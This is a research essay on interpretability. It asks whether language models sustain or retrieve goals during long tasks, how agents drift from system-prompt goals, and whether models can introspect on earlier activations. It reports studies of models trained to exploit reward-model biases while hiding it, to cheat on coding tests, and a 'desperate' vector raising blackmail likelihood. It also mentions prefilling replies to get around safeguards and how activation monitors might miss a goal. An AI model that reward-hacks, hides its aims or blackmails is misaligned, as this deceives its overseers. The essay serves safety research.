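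Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains the short look-ahead in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time from a single position i and measured the change d in the model's predictions there and afterwards. For each feature they calculated

Q = (total change in all later predictions) / (change in the immediate next prediction).

A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.1 and later ones by a total of 0.3 has a Q of 3. Features that mainly serve later positions have a high Q, as expected from pre-caching. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions ahead and checked which features it used.

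At every distance tested, the map relied more on features that helped with the next token than on features with a high Q. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the view that one can predict upcoming tokens from a model's activations mostly because neighbouring tokens call for similar information. But the result covers the features that matter on average over ordinary text, and a mechanism that operates only at the end of a line of verse would hardly affect that average. Features with very high or very low Q were often related to code and other formal text, where a model may need to keep track of structure that it will use later.

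Breadcrumbs could even explain how a model learns to plan rhymes. Human poets choose their words to reach a rhyme, so guessing the rhyme early helps a model predict the next word of a human poem, even without any training signal from the rhyme itself. Whether the resulting representation counts as a goal depends on what it does when the model writes, not on how it arose in training.

### The rhyme as a small goal

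In Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B, a representation of the ending affects words the model writes several tokens later. Changing this representation changes the ending, even though the text so far stays the same. The representation meets the basic requirement for a goal held in the activations, and it shows that a model can work towards an ending it has not yet written. It also fits the rules for a hidden choice, because the prompt and the weights determine it.

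The rhyme is a very limited goal that lasts for about eight tokens. The prompt specifies a couplet, the first line restricts the possible endings to words with a certain sound, and the line break shows when the rhyme is due. The model doesn't have to balance the rhyme against other aims for long or find a new way to reach it after a setback. In the detective story, by contrast, a hidden choice of thief would have to influence the clues over several pages, with nothing in the text to show when or how it should matter.

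Most of the models in these studies are also small by current standards, and planning usually became stronger with size. Newer Claude models may keep track of more than an ending. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 Anthropic study that introduced the J-space, reports that as Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, its J-space contained "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in its reply. These words describe progress through a task, so they are closer to what a model would need to pursue an aim over many steps. But their presence alone doesn't show that Claude used them to decide when to stop.

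## Does anything in the model keep a goal through a long task?

A model that plans a rhyme has to produce it within about eight tokens, but an agent (a language model that carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results) may have to keep to a goal for hundreds of thousands of tokens. Suppose a system prompt tells an agent to manage a share portfolio for maximum profit. After 50,000 tokens of news reports and tables, the agent has to decide what to buy. The goal could still influence that decision in two ways.

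The model could sustain the goal by keeping a vector for "maximise profit" in the residual stream at every position, even in the middle of a table. Or it could retrieve the goal, leaving it in the keys and values of the system prompt until a buying decision produces a query that matches those keys. A suitable probe could be used to distinguish the two, since it would detect a sustained goal at every position and a retrieved goal only where the goal mattered.

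To sustain a goal, a transformer has to write it in again at every new token position, either through attention or from its weights, because the computation at each position starts from the embedding of a single token. Training does little to encourage this where the goal affects no prediction, although features do sometimes appear at positions where they serve no purpose.

### Looking for a standing emotional state

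The closest test of a sustained state concerns emotions. A sustained goal would have to survive unrelated work, much as a person can stay sad about bad news while doing chores. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for a sustained emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. In a test scenario, adding the resulting "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone, and adding the "calm" vector made it less likely.

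The vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the current or next phrase, whoever it belongs to. During a user's message, they reflect the user's apparent emotion. At the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, they reflect the tone of the coming reply. Their values in the reply correlated more strongly with their values at the colon (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59). During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens.

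In 16 test passages, two people had different emotions and the text then mentioned each of them again. At a word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later blocks, while the other person's stayed low. Another test used two messages about a marriage, one going well and one going badly, each followed by the same description of an anniversary party that didn't mention the mood. The later blocks carried a difference in the "happy" vector into the description. The difference peaked at the word "throwing", near the start, continued at a low level through the rest, and was very pronounced at the colon before the reply.

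The researchers then searched directly for a state that stays active at every token. They generated dialogues in which an introduction described a character's emotion, and the character then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. They used a probe to identify the emotion, out of 15 options, from the activations during the character's speech. The probe was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

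Outside these dialogues, on ordinary documents, the probe responded only weakly, and the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned accidental patterns in the generated text, and they report no evidence of a persistently active emotional state belonging to the Assistant or any other character. Such a state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or in the keys and values, from which attention could recall it when needed. The study also covers only emotions in one model, so it doesn't rule out a sustained goal.

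### Attention as a substitute for holding on

The J-space study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a reason to expect this pattern. A model doesn't need to keep earlier representations active in the J-space, which holds only tens of concepts at once, because attention can retrieve them from the cache as long as the block that reads them is high enough. The study compares this with "activity-silent" theories of human working memory, in which the brain can keep an item in temporary changes to its synapses instead of continuous firing, and a cue reactivates it.

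Retrieval has a weakness of its own, because every new token competes for attention. Suppose a goal takes up P tokens and t tokens follow it. If the query matches all of them equally well, the goal's share of the attention is P / (P + t). If the goal's tokens score higher than the rest by Δ, the share is

P · e^Δ / (P · e^Δ + t).

If a 20-token goal is followed by 10,000 other tokens and every token has the same attention score before the softmax, the goal gets 0.2% of the attention. If each goal token scores 8 higher than the others, the goal gets 86%. With a million other tokens, the same difference in scores gives it only 6%.

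Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades when the text after it doesn't depend on it. The experiment ran models on two different prompts followed by the same Wikipedia passage and compared the residual streams along that passage, where any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first blocks, the difference shrank with distance t roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between 0.55 and 0.7, so each doubling of the distance reduced it by 32% to 38%. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained models of the same design, with α between 0.2 and 0.5.

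Xiang also proves that the difference must eventually fall almost as fast as 1/t if attention scores stay within fixed limits. The theorem only applies when t is much larger than P · e^Δ, which can be very large when there is a strong match. For trained models, it is therefore not useful at the text lengths he measured, which reached about 2,000 tokens.

These results fit well with the idea that the model retrieves its goal. Processing the Wikipedia passages didn't require information from the prompt, so the prompt's trace in the residual stream faded, while its keys and values stayed unchanged in the cache. If a passage had ended with a question about the prompt, attention could have retrieved the prompt's content, much as it retrieved a person's emotion at the word "her".

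### Dispositions that training leaves in the weights

Some goals don't depend on the conversation. The J-space study examined a model trained to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have certain biases. The model had learned to exploit these supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, the words "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 concepts in its J-space. They appeared even when the user asked "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

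A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high in its J-space as it began to answer, even when the request mentioned no test it could cheat on. These words did not appear on requests unrelated to coding. The signal was strongest when the researchers made the reply begin with "I", and weaker on average over the first 20 tokens the model wrote on its own.

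Both models had a standing signature in the sense that it recurred across conversations. It came from the weights, so each reply could produce it without any memory of the last one. The researchers took their measurements near the start of replies, so the results don't show whether the signature stays active through a long task. The researchers also only read these concepts in the two models, and did not remove them to see whether the hidden behaviour stopped.

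### A goal on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model represents while it pursues a stated goal. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, including the goal square, and the model reasoned in writing before choosing each move. The researchers trained probes on activations from just before and just after this reasoning.

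Before the model began reasoning, a small neural network probe could reconstruct the grid with about 75% accuracy. The reconstruction was vague about walls but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A linear probe reached only 39% on one grid size where the neural network scored 76%, so the model did not store the map in a simple form. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

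After the reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell to 60%, but a probe for the model's plan identified the next move 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better on activations from before the reasoning, although it got all five right in only 7.3% of cases (chance would be 0.1%). One plausible explanation is that the model no longer needs the whole map in its latest activations once it has worked out a route in writing, because it can still attend to the grid and the reasoning.

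The evidence that these representations control the model's moves is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single block at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced every block at once, either at the tokens of the grid or at the token just before the move. These two results are little evidence of a stored goal, because replacing every block at the grid tokens affects later positions in nearly the same way as changing the grid in the prompt, and replacing every block at the last token also replaces the output.

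The goal was visible to the model at every decision, so the experiment did not test memory either. It does show that other associations can compete with a stated goal. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model had presumably learned in training that keys usually matter in games.

An agent may also represent whether it is still on course. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama-2-7B trained for simulated household tasks. They estimated the value of each step by letting the agent finish the task many times from that point, and found that linear probes on the model's activations could distinguish successful steps from failing ones. In one run, the agent was supposed to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It searched sensibly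 at first, then acted as if the paper were in a drawer that didn't exist. Agents that made this kind of mistake often kept going wrong, even though their activations contained a usable sign of failure. Steering the activations towards the "success" direction improved the agents' results in preliminary tests.

### How much models drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested agents on a share-trading task like the one in the opening example. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift as

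drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (money in shares that serve the goal − money in shares that don't) / total budget.

An agent with a quarter of its money in the wrong shares has a drift of 0.25, and one that has abandoned the goal completely has a drift of 1. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o mini drifted. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

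In ordinary conversations, models become modestly worse at following their instructions over time. In *SEQUOR* (2026), users gave a model constraints to follow over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by up to 12% when there was a single constraint from the start or when new constraints replaced old ones, and it fell more when constraints accumulated. Older models did worse. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

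A model's drift from its goal doesn't always keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared models with a reference that kept to the user's goal, and found that the gap levelled off and that reminding the model of the goal reduced it. Outside pressure can matter more than the length of the task. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that agents broke rules in their system prompts more often when the surrounding material appealed to a competing value such as security or privacy. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

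Fading attention probably explains some of the decline. When Xiang raised an instruction's attention scores as the text grew longer, models followed the instruction better but also began to repeat its wording. A constant boost of the same average size worked just as well, so the benefit came from extra attention to the instruction rather than from exactly offsetting the dilution of attention in longer text.

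Keeping an influence active at every position doesn't solve the problem either. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards a chosen concept at every token, which comes close to an artificial sustained goal. The effect still weakened over a conversation. On turns two to ten, the method scored 0.65 points lower than on the same requests asked separately, and its score on the tenth turn was 0.75. A version trained with earlier turns of conversation included stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. The model apparently had to learn to follow the concept when the conversation history was long.

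### Drift that travels in the text

Menon and colleagues also gave newer models the original system prompt and the full transcript, and had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when they ran the task from the start, continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but had difficulty pursuing it. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it.

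A model can't use another model's cache, so the new agents had to compute their own keys and values from the transcript. They therefore picked up the drift only from the text. A long series of off-goal purchases in the transcript was enough to make some models buy more, even though the instruction to maximise profit was still there.

In another experiment, the same model worked towards profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning mostly did too. The models that failed kept pursuing profit after the prompt stopped asking for it. Their past trades still reflected that goal, and the new stakeholder messages also favoured it because they argued against whichever goal was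 current.

*IHDec* (2026) supports the idea that a model's earlier replies contribute to drift. It examined conversations in which users made requests that conflicted with the system prompt. Replacing the model's past replies with its replies to harmless versions of those requests made the model follow the system prompt better on later turns.

The character a model adopts also seems to depend on recent text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that indicates how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The paper infers that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. We would expect this if the model largely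 rebuilds its character for each reply, although the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far.

A goal can also be recovered without being acted on. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) draws this distinction for constraints that a model still remembers but no longer obeys under social pressure. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, agents first had to reduce emissions and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most models put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the environmental ones they already held, even though they had explicit instructions to use the whole budget. Perhaps new money prompted the models to consult the goal and the old holdings did not, but Menon and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations.

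### What counts as having a goal

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, an online dialogue from the time of GPT-4, habryka and dxu discuss whether next-token training can produce goals at all. dxu proposes that a system has a goal representation when it is easier to specify the desired outcome than the steps that lead there. A few fixed rules are enough to play perfect noughts and crosses, so a program for it needs no goal. A list of the right trades in a changing market would be endless, but "maximise profit" is short. On this view, a system that can turn this short description into suitable actions is reasoning towards a goal.

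habryka doubts that pretraining rewards such reasoning over many tokens. Someone working on a hard problem learns to restate it from time to time so as not to lose track of it. A language model in pretraining always receives the true preceding text, whatever it predicted, so it gains nothing by choosing a token that would make later ones easier. It would restate the problem only where human writers do. habryka calls such a model a "1-token reasoner".

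dxu replies that short steps of reasoning may combine into long ones. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on searches of 800 positions, yet it plays better still when it can search more. And if the training text came from a system that planned far ahead, a model could imitate it well only by doing some of that planning inside a forward pass.

A commenter pointed out that errors at later tokens do train the activations at earlier ones, as in pre-caching. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for computing activations that will be useful later, but not for writing tokens that will be useful later. habryka accepted the correction and revised the dialogue. Both participants also thought a little reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to remind itself of its task. Developers now train chatbots with reinforcement learning, so a limit that applies only to pretraining may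 not apply to current agents.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, set out two philosophical standards for whether a system has beliefs and desires. According to interpretationism, it has them if its behaviour is complex enough and they best explain that behaviour. Its desires are the outcomes that its actions promote, and its internal workings don't directly matter. According to representationalism, it needs internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing its behaviour.

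Coding agents split a large task into parts, write a plan, run tests and change their approach when something fails. An interpretationist can naturally describe this behaviour in terms of what the agent wants and believes. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: users supply the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of training, system prompt and user instructions instead of a single set of desires.

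The first complication seems weak to me as an objection to having goals, since employees also pursue aims that someone else has set.

The lack of memory between sessions matters more for lifelong values than for an aim that only has to last for one task. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have desires, because small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that every session creates a separate agent with its own desires, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote the day before. Another is that a single stable desire, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but expect representationalists to find it easier to settle because researchers can inspect a model's activations directly.

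### Stored and rebuilt goals

An agent behaves the same, apart from rounding errors, whether the program keeps the cache or recomputes it from the text, so the choice seems irrelevant to both philosophical standards.

What the model uses to recover the goal matters more. At each decision, an agent could read a representation of the original instruction or infer its aim from everything in the context, including its own past actions. The two methods give the same result as long as the actions fit the instruction. After a mistake they can diverge, because an agent that infers its aim from its behaviour may treat the mistake as evidence of what it is trying to do. Each further mistake then adds evidence for the wrong goal. The behaviour in the takeover experiments looks like this, although a model could also behave this way if it read the instruction correctly and gave it too little weight.

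A trading agent can always reread the instruction "maximise profit", but a model that has chosen the gardener as the thief without writing it down has no such sentence to reread. If, at later positions, it infers the culprit again from the clues, it may pick the butler instead. The choice would stay fixed while the clues remain ambiguous only if later positions could read a representation of it from the cache.

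For an interpretationist, a goal that the agent reliably rebuilds is as real as one it holds continuously, because both explain the same behaviour. A representationalist has to decide whether a representation counts as a goal while it is unused in the cache. People keep most of their aims out of mind most of the time, and a doctor still wants to cure her patients while she is asleep. By that standard, a representation in the cache could count as a goal if, through attention, it reliably influences the decisions it concerns.

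Anyone monitoring an agent's activations would see a sustained goal at any point in the task, but might see a retrieved goal only when the agent makes a decision. A check made while the agent was formatting a table could miss the retrieved goal.

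## Can a model report on its own earlier internal states?

If a goal or choice is in the cache but not in the text, the simplest way to find out about it would be to ask the model. Later positions can read what earlier ones computed, so the model could in principle answer accurately. But it could also imitate the descriptions of thoughts in its training text, and even a correct answer may not come from examining its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training.

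To check a report, an experimenter has to know what the internal state was. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, uses concept injection for this. He steers the model with a vector for a known concept, much as in the rhyme experiments, and then asks the model about its internal state. To get the vector for "bread", he takes the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for other words. The text stays the same, so nobody could detect the change by reading the conversation.

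The text stays the same, so nobody could detect the change by reading the conversation.

Lindsey requires a model's report to be accurate and to be caused by the state it describes. The causal link must be internal, which excludes a model that infers its state from its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it. If injecting a vector for "love" makes a model answer "I am thinking about love", the vector may only have made "love" the most probable end to a stock phrase. Asking whether there is an injected thought is a better test, because a vector for "love" does not directly make the answer "yes" more probable.

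### Detecting an injected concept

In the main experiment, Lindsey told several Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their networks and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injections used 50 randomly chosen concepts and started just before the question. To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings, a moderate injection strength and a block about two-thirds of the way up the network. The released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate on this prompt is probably below 3%.

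When the model failed, it usually denied that there was anything to detect. After an injection of "ocean", it once wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. The vector had affected the model's words, but the model did not report the injection. Successful replies often added details, such as that the thought felt artificial, and Lindsey warns that these may be made up.

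The experiment doesn't test whether a model can report on an earlier state. The injection continued throughout the reply, so the altered vector was present in the same column that produced the answer, and higher blocks could have detected it there without using the cache.

### A push towards "yes"

An injection might turn a "no" into a "yes" simply by making the model more agreeable or less certain. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes this as a confound in any yes-or-no version of the test. To check for it, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers. Smaller models may differ. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Godet found that injections in Mistral 22B shifted the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as the answer to the introspection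 question.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used controls that resemble the original question more closely. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and also asked whether a different model had received an injection. With the injection in certain blocks, Qwen answered yes about the other model about as often as about itself, so its reports there are weak evidence of introspection. Block 30 gave better results, with an average detection rate of 54%. But at the highest strength in that block, Qwen also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It never made these false claims as often as it reported an injected thought, but much of the detection rate could still come from a bias towards answering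 yes.

Another way to answer the objection is to remove "yes" and "no" from the task. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and added a concept vector at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the changed token or answer "none", and a general push towards agreement doesn't favour one label over another. They took the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model could not have inferred it from text it had already written.

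| Model | Right token, with an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The table gives averages over six kinds of label. Random guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. Random vectors of the same length gave accuracy below 10%, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the models' success. These figures overstate how well the models do on concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. They still show that small models can report a change at an earlier position. The injection affected only one token, so information about it could reach the final position only through the keys and values of earlier positions.

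### Thoughts and text

An injected vector might act like an imaginary word in the prompt. Lindsey tested this by injecting an unrelated concept at the tokens of a sentence, then asking the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the Claude models did well above chance on the two tasks together, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best, so the injection had not replaced the text. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since some attention heads could retrieve the words while others retrieve the more abstract content of higher blocks.

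A related objection is that the model notices an oddly prominent word and infers from it that someone has injected a thought. Lederman and Mahowald made such a word visible by replacing "Ok", the model's acknowledgement of the instructions in the original prompt, with the concept itself, such as "Bread". With the replacement but no injection, neither model ever reported an injection. With an injection, the visible word raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. When Zou and colleagues put the concept words in the prompt without an injection, models did not pick out the words' positions.

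The vector could also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect an injected thought would give it a way to do so. Lindsey gave the model another way to bring up bread by telling it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that two open models also continued to detect injections when the prompt penalised any mention of a concept.

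In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) manipulated the text more strongly, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They did not intervene on its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often classified these trials as injections. The researchers then added manipulation of the prompt as a third possible answer. Llama performed near chance, Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

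Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anything unusual. This is a good objection to the claim that models can recognise an injection as such, but a weaker one to the claim that they have some access to their internal states, because an instruction to be obsessed with a concept also changes the activations. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could detect the resulting state without being able to tell what caused it.

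### The intention test

Users can write part of a chatbot's reply themselves and have the model continue from there. People often do this to get around a model's safeguards, so it is useful for a model to recognise words it would not have chosen. Lindsey used this situation to test whether Claude checks its earlier activations, without asking about injected thoughts:

1. The model reads a sentence, and the user asks which word comes to mind.
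2. The experimenter fills in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude normally says that it was an accident.
4. The experimenter runs the same conversation again, but adds the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now disowns the word less often, and sometimes makes up a reason why the sentence brought bread to mind.

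Two controls narrow down the explanation. A vector for a random other word had less effect than the matching one, so the model wasn't just reacting to any change in its activations. When Lindsey added the matching vector after the inserted word, at the tokens of the user's follow-up question, Claude was not as willing to accept the word. If a general association with bread were enough, the later vector should have had the same effect.

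The result suggests that Claude's judgment depended on the cache. The text was the same in every run, and step 4 injected nothing into the columns for "bread" or the follow-up question. The injection could therefore affect those columns only through the cached keys and values at the sentence. If Claude had judged the inserted word only by rereading the sentence and working out again what it would have said, the injection would have made no difference.

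It is less certain that Claude reads an intention, because the vector might instead change the stored meaning of the sentence, making the sentence seem related to bread and "bread" a natural reply. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy the sentence accurately, to check whether the injection had overwritten the words, but a change in meaning could leave the words intact. On either explanation, Claude's judgement of its earlier reply depends partly on what it computed before that reply.

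The effect was largest with injections slightly above the middle block. Injecting at the block that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. Lindsey suggests that an attention head could compare the word in the reply with the model's earlier prediction. Training might well produce such a head, because knowing whether a word was expected helps predict the next one.

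### States that nobody injected

Models never encounter injected vectors in training, so their reports on these vectors may be weak evidence about how they report on ordinary states. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, address this by using vectors taken from real prompts. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to "think of a food" and explain why that food was interesting, then asked it whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They paired each prompt of this kind with one of the same length that named a topic, such as "Describe haggis".

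In one version, the model answered freely and correctly reported that the words were its own. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's request with those from the haggis prompt. In all eight subject areas, this swap could make the model say that someone else had started its answer, although the best moment for the swap varied. In another version, the researchers began the answer themselves with words like "Haggis is". In the five areas tested, the model gave the correct verdict, "prefilled", a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers swapped in the cache of the matching request, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

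The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The verdict therefore depends on what the cache contains at that moment, rather than on a judgement the model stored while writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey take the cached vectors to be the model's intention, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because the replacement vectors came from a request that named haggis. A model that only reread "Describe haggis" and compared it with an answer about another food would reach the same verdict. A better test would use two requests that lead to different topics without naming them.

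The unaltered runs are more suggestive. Haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food", but the model usually recognised that it hadn't chosen that opening. It could have compared haggis with a food it had already chosen, or worked out afresh that it would have been unlikely to pick haggis. The same two explanations could apply to the model that always said yes to 7.

Other studies have asked models to classify their own natural activations, but Singh and colleagues show that a model can do this without any access to those activations. In one such study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements, for example that Rome is the capital of France. They used the activations to measure how strongly the model favoured the true or the false answer, and sorted the statements into three groups on that basis. After seeing some examples, the model had to predict the group for new statements.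 Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", which contain nothing that the model computed from the statement. This classifier was right 50% of the time for Llama's groups and 57% for Gemma's. A model could therefore do as well as Llama and Gemma did by learning which words tend to belong to which group.

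### Detection through the cache alone

*Latent Introspection* uses the original yes-or-no question but ends the injection before asking it. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on a fixed first exchange and added a concept vector in blocks 21 to 42 while the program built the cache. They then removed the vector and asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. They began the reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token was "yes".

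The model couldn't infer the injection from its earlier reply, because the researchers had fixed that reply in advance. They also injected nothing into the columns for the question and the answer, so any effect had to come from the cached keys and values of the first exchange.

With a plain description of the experiment, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how later positions can read earlier activations through the cache. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection and to 0.8% without one, where "yes" is a false positive.

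Results from other prompts don't fit the idea that the explanation taught the model how to introspect. When the question was only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text of the same length as the document worked better than the document. The effect also differed between models. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the rates of correct answers with and without an injection. Guessing scores 50%.

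| Model | Plain description | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% |

A prompt that helps one model can make another perform worse than chance, so a low detection rate with a single prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

The researchers also tested whether injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the question. Injections changed the answers to factual questions with a clear yes or no by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length also had almost no effect. But some questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than the introspection question did. The 39.1-point shift with the explanatory document is larger than any of these, but uncertainty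 could account for some of the weaker results.

A model may detect more than its final answer shows. The researchers applied the language modeling head to the residual stream in earlier blocks (the logit lens) to see what the model would have answered at each point. The signal for "yes" appeared around block 48, was strongest between blocks 58 and 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 blocks. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their much larger models. In trials where these models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" against "no" in the middle blocks were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. Injections lowered these odds on unrelated questions, which is further evidence that they don't push the models towards "yes" in general.

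### Noticing a change without reading its content

A model's report that something is unusual would be of little use for learning its hidden goal if the model couldn't identify what was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald argue that their models detect injected concepts without access to the content. Qwen3-235B correctly named the injected concept in at most 14% of trials, depending on the block. When it detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). A model with a partial view of the concept should make related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread", but Qwen's guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words.

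Timing supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the block. The injected vector was still acting on each new token, so it had more time to steer the reply towards the right word before a later guess. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the user's message. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was in the later blocks. The cache was enough for the model to notice a change, but naming the concept often depended on continued steering.

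*Latent Introspection* gives some evidence that content can also be recovered from the cache. After injecting a vector for one of nine concepts and then removing it, the researchers asked the model to choose the concept's number from a shuffled list. The answer was a digit, so a mere tendency to say "death" would not help much. The model's choice revealed 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept with the plain description, 1.05 bits with the explanatory document and 1.66 bits with the best prompt, out of a maximum of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. With the best prompt, a readout from block 62 identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

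Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection has lasting effects. A concept still active in the cache could make its entry in the list stand out without the model recognising that it had been injected. *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. Among its 24 prompts, those that improved detection in the 32B model also tended to improve identification, which suggests a shared ability, but the two larger models showed no significant correlation.

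### How models detect a change

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts, using 500 concepts. The researchers found features, which they call gates, that make the model answer "no" by default. Other features, called evidence carriers, respond to an injection and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". Each evidence carrier responds to certain kinds of change, and together the hundreds of thousands of them can cover many concepts.

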